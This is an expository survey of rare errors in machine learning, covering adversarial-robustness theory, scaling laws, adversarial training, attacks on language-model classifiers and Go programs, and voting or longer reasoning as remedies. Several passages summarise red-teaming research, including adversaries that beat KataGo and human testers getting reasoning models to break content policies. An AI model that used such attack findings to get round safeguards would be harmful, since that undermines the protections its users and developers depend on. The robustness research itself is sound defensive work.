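*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which robustness takes far more examples than accuracy. Each of the d input coordinates contains a signal of size about 1, whose sign depends on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A learner can use a single training example as its weights and get 99% of new inputs right, because the noise in the weights and the noise in a new input mostly cancel.

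An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε benefits from every weight, as in the linear calculation, and most of these weights are noise. Averaging n examples reduces this noise by a factor of √n, so the attacker's effect is smaller than the signal once n is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, this number grows in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for d = 3,072 inputs.

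Their experiments fit this explanation. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. But the need for extra data depends on the task. In a second model, where every input is +1 or −1, rounding each altered input to the nearer value removes small changes, so robustness needs no more examples than accuracy.

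Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider the number of parameters instead. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input, so when L is small, small changes in the input have small effects on the output. They prove that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have an L of at least order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and the noise level. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, roughly d times as many as fitting it without requiring smoothness.

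The proof first bounds the chance that one fixed function matches n random labels. It assumes input distributions that spread out like the sphere. On these, a function with a small L is nearly constant, so the chance is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting.

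Bubeck and Sellke estimate that the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset really vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust model would need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between their estimate and these results highly speculative. For ImageNet, they predict that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters.

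The law gives a necessary condition, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile. It also applies only when the labels are noisy and the model fits that noise. Nakkiran's black and white images meet both conditions, and stopping training early avoided the problem there, as Bubeck and Sellke suggest it could. The two spheres have no label noise, so the law doesn't explain their adversarial examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about how the inputs are spread out, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers examples that depend on one another and models with several outputs.

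Recent papers explain adversarial examples in different ways, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attributes them to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one affects others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept, and argues that removing them would require lowering that dimension.

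### Average-case bounds under search

As Schmidt and colleagues note, none of this contradicts a generalisation bound, provided that the adversarial examples have a small total probability under the training distribution. A search draws its inputs from a different distribution, which the bound doesn't cover. The first network made no errors on 10 million random samples from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A search that nearly always ends at an error therefore finds errors more than three million times as often as random sampling does, which is an extreme case of the density-ratio problem.

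The *robust error*, the probability that a random input has an error within a given distance, is more informative here. It equals the expected error at distance zero and rises with distance. For the cap that covers a millionth of the sphere in 500 dimensions, the robust error is about 0.6% at a distance of 0.1, 50% at 0.21 and 97% at 0.3. We can therefore infer little about robust error from an expected error of one in a million, even at short distances.

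A small error set can be far from typical inputs. In the 30-bit example, the average string differs from s in 15 bits. A nearby error can also be hard to find. From a typical point on the sphere, a random step of length 0.42, twice the distance to the cap, would land in the cap less than once in 10³⁰ tries. The gradient makes the search practical by giving a direction to move in. Keeping a model's weights secret protects it only partly, because an attacker can compute gradients on a different network, and many of the resulting examples will also cause errors in the secret model.

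*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a method for converting a classifier with low expected error into one with a provable limit on its robust error. On the concentric spheres, though, the guarantee covers smaller changes to the input than the best possible classifier could withstand, and it can be weak when the permitted robust error is much larger than the original classifier's error rate.

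## Whether more training compute removes rare errors

Developers can spend extra training compute on a larger model, on more examples, or on searching for errors and training on them. As models and datasets grow, the average loss usually falls toward a limit as a *power law*. Each doubling removes about the same proportion of the remaining gap, so the loss never reaches the limit. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation in which the errors that remain are on rare inputs.

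### Learning the common skills first

Their model assumes that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a certain fact or adding two numbers. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and each input needs only one. An input needs the k-th most common skill with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Networks learn the skills in order of frequency. Let the average loss be a on inputs whose skill the network has and b on the rest. With n skills, the expected loss is approximately

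a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, n grows more slowly with the number of training examples D, as D^(1/(α+1)), because examples of the rarer skills turn up less often.

Suppose α = 1 and the loss is 0 on inputs whose skill the network has and 1 on the rest. A network with 1,000 skills fails on about 0.06% of inputs. A network ten times as large has 10,000 skills and fails on about 0.006%. If learning a skill takes 100 examples of it, the smaller network needs about 160 million training examples and the larger one about 16 billion.

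The uniform error is 1 for both networks. The larger network still fails on every input that needs the 10,001st skill or any later one. Each of these skills is needed at most once in about 160 million inputs, but one input in about 16,000 needs one of them.

For language models, α seems to be much smaller than 1. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models and found an α of 0.083 for the six smallest (the largest didn't fit the trend). At that value, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters, or about 8,500 times as many examples if data is the limiting factor.

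In this model, some rare errors always remain because the list of skills is infinite. If the list were finite, a large enough network could learn every skill. Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. As the networks or datasets grew, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

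On real text, the Pythia models' loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as expected if the smaller models lacked a single skill. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them takes several skills.

Frequency is probably not the only thing that determines the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the frequency model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. Its alternative "Domino" model predicts that the loss falls equally fast with size and with steps. Both models wrongly predict no benefit from size when the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k. The Domino model also gives a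 power law, so it predicts that the tail of rare errors shrinks at a different rate but never reaches zero.

### A one-bit memory task

In the skill-frequency model, a network that has learned a skill applies it correctly every time. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks that had learned to remember a single bit, the only skill their task needs, did not always do it correctly.

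Each string in the task alternates between instructions and bits. After "w" (write), the network should store the next bit. After "i" (ignore), the next bit doesn't matter. After "r" (read), the next bit has to be the one most recently stored. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the last bit must be 0 because 0 is the only bit stored. The target function gives the correct bit after every read.

Each training string had 512 symbols, which made up 256 instructions. The first instruction was always a write and the last was always a read. Each of the others had an 80% chance of being an ignore, a 10% chance of being a write and a 10% chance of being a read. Every valid string could therefore appear in training, but strings with very many or very few ignores hardly ever did. For example, the chance that a given stretch of 100 instructions is all ignores is about 2 in 10 billion.

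To measure errors on such strings, Liu and colleagues used two test sets with about 350,000 reads each. One contained *sparse* strings, with 98% ignores, and the other *dense* strings, with 10%. In a sparse string, the chance of 100 ignores in a row from a given point is 13%. A typical sparse string is about 10¹⁷ times as probable in the test set as in training, so the density-ratio bound isn't useful here.

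The experiments compared two designs, the Transformer and the LSTM. A *Transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, uses *attention*, which means that at each position it computes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. An *LSTM* is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Both can represent the target function exactly, and two layers are enough for a Transformer, so the errors can't come from limits on what the networks can represent.

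The main Transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and was trained on 160,000 strings. Nearly all the Transformers made no errors in 26,508 reads on 1,000 new strings from the training distribution, but they made sporadic errors on sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and rose and fell erratically within a single run.

An LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either test set in any of 100 runs, after training on one twentieth as many strings. This doesn't prove a perfect match, because even if the reads were independent, 350,000 error-free reads would only show that a single network's error rate is below about 9 in a million, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues note that LSTMs might fail when they must remember the bit for much longer.

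The difference probably comes from how the two designs find the bit. An LSTM only has to keep it in memory until the next write, while a Transformer has to pick out the latest write from all the earlier positions. Liu and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. In longer strings, attention spreads over more positions, which dilutes the contribution of the right one. If attention is concentrated on a single position, that position can be the wrong one.

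Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers to look for ways to reduce rare errors. Training three or ten times as long, on either new or repeated strings, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense strings. They also tried 64 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, with up to about 100 million parameters. The paper's main text lists network size among the changes that help, but its appendix reports no consistent relationship between size and error rate.

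Some *regularisers*, changes to training that discourage overly complicated fits, did much better. Randomly dropping half of the values that represent the input symbols cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalties that made attention more concentrated cut them about tenfold. On dense strings, the most useful change was to keep the numbers that mark each symbol's position constant instead of training them. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors.

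Training on the rare strings worked best by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues used a mixture of one third sparse strings, one third dense strings and one third more typical ones (90% ignores according to the main text, 80% according to the appendix). The error rate fell sharply on all three kinds, and in 6 of 25 runs the tests found no errors. The paper's conclusion lists this method among those that "work perfectly", but that is too strong because the other 19 runs produced errors.

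The choice of training strings mattered much more than their number. Even with ten times as many ordinary strings, the chance of seeing even one run of 100 ignores is at most about 5%, whereas the mixture contains thousands of such runs. The mixture works by making the rare strings common, which requires knowing in advance which strings will be rare in training and important in use.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Liu and colleagues put the same task into English, with one person switching a light on or off and another eating fruit, and tested several models with up to 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better, but all got worse as the sequences grew longer. These models are several generations old. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that similar failures of attention cause some of language models' reasoning errors, but they didn't test this.

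### Adversarial training

With images, nobody can list the inputs on which a classifier will fail, so developers have to search for them. Adversarial training makes the search part of training. It tries to solve

min_w E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

where x is an image with label y, and δ is a change of at most ε to each of its input values. The inner maximisation is the search, usually by projected gradient descent, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. Because each training step changes the network, the next one needs a new search. With ten search steps per image, one step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

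This objective lies between the expected error and the uniform error because it takes the worst case around each image but averages over images. The search can also miss the worst change, so harmful changes may exist even when the training loss is low.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training improves with scale on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated up to 100 million synthetic ones for each network. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

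L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. These constants are for synthetic images of perfect quality. The last term is larger for the images that the generators actually produced (0.56 for one of the best generators). Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to *robust accuracy*, the proportion of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

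For a network with 300 million parameters trained on 100 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of about 74%. Making both the network and the dataset 100 times as large takes 10,000 times as much compute and raises the prediction to about 85%. With an infinite network and infinite data, only the 0.48 term remains, and robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

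Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of test images under a standard set of four attacks and 93.68% without an attack. The first figure was a record when they published it in 2024, up from 71.07%. The network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including some repeats. They estimate that people would get about 90% right under attack, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ training operations to match them. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time, and up to a billion times what their best network used.

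The figure of 10³⁰ is a long extrapolation, since all the experiments behind it together used a little over 10²² operations. It also depends on training methods staying the same, but part of the improvement in those experiments came from using compute more efficiently, by training smaller networks on more images. One of the networks beat the previous record with the same compute and less than a third as many parameters.

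Incorrect labels in the benchmark help explain the plateau at 90%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong, and could not reliably recognise 727 of them as examples of the original label. Some no longer showed any clear object, and others showed a different one, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images invalid, because the attack has changed the right answer but the benchmark still uses the original label. A classifier that matched the target function exactly would be marked wrong on such images.

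Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network's other 1,902 errors are real, so most of the shortfall remains. The human estimate of 90% is also rough, because it is based on three people from the same laboratory and assumes they would have recognised every altered image that the network got right. Its agreement with the fitted plateau may be partly a coincidence.

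### More data or more compute

Because each image in these experiments appeared about once, the larger datasets also took more compute to train on. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effects of dataset size and compute. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total compute constant by going through the smaller subsets more often. Each doubling of the number of images added about five percentage points of robust accuracy. When they kept the images fixed and increased only the compute, robust accuracy improved much less and began to level off.

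They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 rather than adversarial training. The output of such a network can't change by more than the input does, so one can prove for a given image that no small enough change will alter the answer. The changes they allowed were about a twelfth as large, in Euclidean distance, as the largest ones in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, so the percentages are not comparable.

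The networks were large enough for the available data. With enough passes through the training set, they could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and with proven robustness, but they did much worse on new images. The main problem was what the first section calls estimation error. Prach and Lampert expect that larger networks would help if there were far more data.

They also prove that robustness can require a very large amount of data. Suppose an input has 26 coordinates that are each +1 or −1, and a 27th that is tiny. The label is a function of the first 26 coordinates, chosen at random from all possible functions. The sign of the 27th coordinate gives the label, so a classifier that uses only this sign is always right.

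But an attacker can set the tiny coordinate to zero with a tiny change. A robust classifier therefore has to compute the function from the other 26 coordinates, and that function has about 67 million separate entries. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, and a learner can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. Each further coordinate doubles the number of entries. In the task of Schmidt and colleagues from the previous section, the amount of data needed grew only with the square root of the number of input coordinates.

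Real labels aren't random functions, so this is an extreme case, but CIFAR-10 resembles it in one way. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy. These faint patterns are like the fragile features from the previous section, so robust training has to learn harder patterns from the same images.

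### Language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two families of language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Attackers altered inputs that a model had classified correctly to try to make it fail.

Size alone did not reliably protect models against attacks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack success rate rose as the models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models were about as accurate as the smaller ones on ordinary spam, or slightly better, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal their greater vulnerability.

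Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. This took little compute compared with the original training. For one strength of attack on the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the original compute cut the success rate from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but more compute overall, because they use more compute per example.

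When attacks differed slightly from those in training, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. No model was reliably robust to attacks that differed more. Similarly, training on a mixture of strings in the flip-flop experiment helped on the kinds of input that the mixture covered.

Attackers can use more compute too, and their success rate rose smoothly as they did. At every model size in the study, attackers benefited more than defenders when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues, though they tested no models large enough to show this. The result also depends on the particular methods used, and they expect that finding training examples with less compute could favour the defenders.

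### Superhuman Go programs

Go should be an easier case. The rules determine who has won, so there are no ambiguous labels, and an attacker can make only legal moves. The best programs are also far stronger than any person. But earlier researchers had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary was generally weak but won by steering the game towards circular groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Amateurs can learn to handle these positions easily.

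Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, 0.08% of training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions like those that had beaten the program. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variant of its old strategy. The developer also added positions from two newer adversaries, but another adversary beat the version that followed.

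The second defence repeated this process for nine rounds. In each round, the program trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the adversary from the final round, which the program had not yet trained against, won 90% of its games after training with 26% as much compute as the program. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much compute as the program, won 81%.

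For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that detects local patterns on the board, with a Transformer. They trained it to professional level, but the same kind of attack still beat it, so the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. They suspect it comes from *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An opponent that makes the same mistake is unlikely to build circular groups, so the positions that would correct the mistake rarely arise.

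This may also explain why architecture mattered a lot in the flip-flop experiment but little in Go. An LSTM has a built-in memory that suits the flip-flop task, and it can learn to use that memory on rare strings by training on ordinary ones. Neither Go architecture has a comparable built-in mechanism for judging circular groups, and ordinary games give the networks little reason to learn one.

Covering the rare inputs was also harder in Go. Liu and colleagues could generate as many sparse and dense strings as they wanted, while Tseng and colleagues could add only the variants that some adversary had already found. People see only minor differences between these variants and find them about equally easy to handle. The programs seem to have learned a separate response to each variant instead of the general rule, so the next one could still beat them.

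Nine rounds of training did make deeper search a better defense against the attack. The attack had kept working against the original KataGo even when the program searched many moves ahead, but an adversary needed much more compute to beat the hardened version as its search became deeper. With about a thousand times the search that makes KataGo superhuman, the hardened version still lost 42% of its games to the final adversary.

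## Whether more computation per answer removes rare errors

A Go program can use more computation on each move by searching further ahead, without changing its trained network. Developers can likewise use more computation on each answer from a language model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and combining the answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes the second approach as the most common.

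How much extra computation per answer helps depends on the kind of error. A *random error* varies between repeated runs on the same input, which can happen because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A *systematic error* recurs whenever the model gets the same input.

### Voting over repeated runs

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of 11 runs is wrong only if at least six of them are, which has probability

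Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. With 21 runs it is about 1.4 in a million.

Suppose that a model errs independently in 10% of runs on 99% of inputs, and in 90% of runs on the other 1%. A single run is wrong 10.8% of the time overall. A majority vote of 11 runs is wrong 1.03% of the time, almost entirely because of the hard inputs, where the vote is wrong 99.97% of the time. Adding more runs brings the overall error rate closer to 1% but never below it. On the hard inputs, voting is worse than a single run, which is right 10% of the time.

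Majority voting takes many runs on inputs where the model is right only slightly more than half the time. If the model errs in 45% of runs, a majority vote needs about 540 runs to reduce its error rate to 1%. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common.

Adding votes can therefore raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right in 85% of runs on 60% of questions and in 40% of runs on the rest. Accuracy is 67% with one run and 71% with five, but it falls towards 60% as the number of runs grows. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in experiments with language models and also attributed it to a mixture of easy and difficult questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowers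 small models' accuracy on most hard science problems.

### Correcting a program with random queries

Voting can't fix systematic errors because every run gets the same input. For some functions, though, we can compute the value at one input from the values at other inputs chosen at random. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) uses this property, called *random self-reducibility*, to correct unreliable programs.

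A function f is *linear* in their sense if f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r, which means that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To find f(x), we pick r at random, ask the program for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract.

Let x + r be the string x with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. Parity functions on 30-bit strings are linear under this addition, so the value at x is 0 if the values at r and x + r match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a program for one of these functions is always wrong on a fixed 1% of strings, about 10.7 million of them. If r is chosen uniformly at random, x + r is also uniformly random, because each string equals x + r for exactly one r. The program is therefore wrong on r and on x + r 1% of the time each, so the value computed from the pair is wrong at most 2% of the time. The majority result from 11 independently chosen values of r is wrong less than 3 times in 100 million,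 even when x is one of the strings on which the program always fails.

We can choose 19 random strings once and use them for every x. With a probability above 99.9%, the corrected program is then right on all of the roughly one billion strings, even though the original program had an expected error of 1% and was not retrained.

According to lecture notes from MIT, the original program can be wrong on up to an eighth of inputs and each pair will still fail at most a quarter of the time. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the method also includes a tester, which checks whether a program is accurate enough to correct.

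Polynomials have a similar property. Over a finite field with enough elements, we can compute the value of a polynomial of degree d at x from its values at d + 1 other points, each of which is random on its own. If the degree is 20 and a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, a set of 21 queries includes a wrong answer at most 21% of the time, so voting over repeated sets still works. Gemmell, Lipton and Rubinfeld extended this result to other domains, including the rational numbers.

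The method needs a known formula that gives f(x) in terms of f at random points, and a program that is usually right on such points. Most learned tasks have neither. For example, nobody knows a formula that determines whether a photograph contains a beetle from the answers for randomly chosen images. Adding two photographs produces an image unlike those in training, so a model with a low error rate on ordinary photographs may still often be wrong on the sum. No formula of this kind could recover the target that outputs 1 only on the string s, because its values on other strings give no information about its value on s.

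If the target has this structure, a developer may not need a learned model. For example, someone who knows that the target is a parity function can determine it from about 51 random examples, by the earlier finite-class bound. Self-correction is more useful for numerical programs that are fast but sometimes wrong, such as ones for multiplication.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on at least one long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as well, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model GPT-4.1 mini, with voting, made every move correctly.

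Each move used a separate call to the model. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model returned one move and the resulting position.

The model made an error about once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Meyerson and colleagues therefore kept sampling answers to each step until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

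1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. With k = 2, the chance would be about 35%.

The run required a lead of three (k = 3), so it needed at least three answers per step, or more than three million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for s steps grows in proportion to s ln s. In theory, a lead of four would give a 95% chance of completing about 50 billion steps. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models the team considered.

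Splitting the task into single moves was essential. If each call had covered 10,000 moves at the same error rate, only about one answer in 22,000 would have been entirely correct, and finding two that agreed would have taken a very large number of calls.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This shows that most errors were random, but the sample was too small to rule out a few systematic ones. Even if about 300 of the million steps went wrong every time, the sample could have missed them all, and a single such step would have ruined the solution.

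Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the team allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and on fewer when it discarded both kinds. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, so excessive length was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong.

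The right answer won at one step only after 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and concluded that disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues don't know why a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest.

### Steps on which voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on a different puzzle and found steps on which the wrong answer was more common than the right one. In *Checkers Jumping*, a player swaps two blocks of n pieces each along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again put the optimal strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error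 rates above 50%. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini once n reached 12, when the solution has only 168 moves, and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15.

The formula for a lead of k votes shows why more votes didn't help. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to the wrong answer, that answer wins 77% of the time when the required lead is three votes and 98% of the time when it is ten.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, also has the model predict several moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before it, and then combines the predictions for the current step. Like random self-reduction, it gets the same answer from different questions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, whereas single-move voting failed beyond n = 11. But LEAD looks ahead only when the first n votes disagree. If the model gives the same wrong answer on a step 90% of the time, all 12 votes for n = 12 would agree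 on that answer 28% of the time, and LEAD would accept it.

Rephrasing is a more general way to vary a question, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest it for steps where errors persist. But a hard question usually stays hard when rephrased, whereas x + r is a typical input even when x is not. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that more varied perturbations don't raise the maximum accuracy of majority voting, because the errors remain just as correlated.

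Another option is to poll different models. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed considerably between models, which suggests that this could work, but the evidence from question answering is less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Including weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy below the best model's, but the 87% figure is direct evidence that the errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so this problem may grow as models improve.

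Towers of Hanoi also has features that many tasks lack. The strategy was known in advance, the task divided naturally into tiny steps, and each step had one right answer, so a program could check whether two answers matched exactly. The team could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the solution. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, which is coming up with the plan. In early experiments with a system that also had to divide up the task itself, voting raised the success rate to 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and to 95% for two six-digit numbers.

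### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning could correct systematic errors that voting leaves in place, because a model may find a mistake while working through a problem. It often improves accuracy, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which it reduces accuracy. One task is to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added to the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, which kept returning to the irrelevant details.

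In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on them and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The results varied by model. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the fruit task when the researchers changed its reasoning budget. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shorter answers to 30% in its longer ones, but only when the researchers let it choose how long to reason. That comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model may reason for longer on questions it was already likely to get wrong. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The tasks show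 that longer reasoning can introduce errors on inputs a model would otherwise handle, but not how common such inputs are.

Longer reasoning has also helped against attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. On many tasks where the rules and the right answer were clear, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. Human testers needed 11 attempts on average to get o1-preview to break a content policy at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. When it was unclear whether the policy allowed a request, attackers kept finding loopholes, and longer reasoning made little difference.

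A measured attack success rate near zero still leaves room for rare failures, and Zaremba and colleagues say that these models can be broken. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw similar gains in smaller open models, but more reasoning made models less robust when their intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the training data. If so, longer reasoning helps least on the inputs furthest from the training data.

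### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of several reasoning models was random. They use a standard identity,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error of the model's average output over many runs, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. In their coding tasks, for example, passing a software test counts as 1 and failing it as 0. If a model passes a test in a fraction q of runs, its mean squared error is

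1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q).

A model that fails 10% of the time has a bias term of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so 90% of its error is variance. One that fails 90% of the time has a bias term of 0.81 and the same variance, so only 10% of its error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

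Averaging E runs of o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for a system acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found in all ten comparisons that turning on a model's reasoning mode made two independent wrong answers more likely to match. With reasoning on, agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right. None of the tested methods for weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

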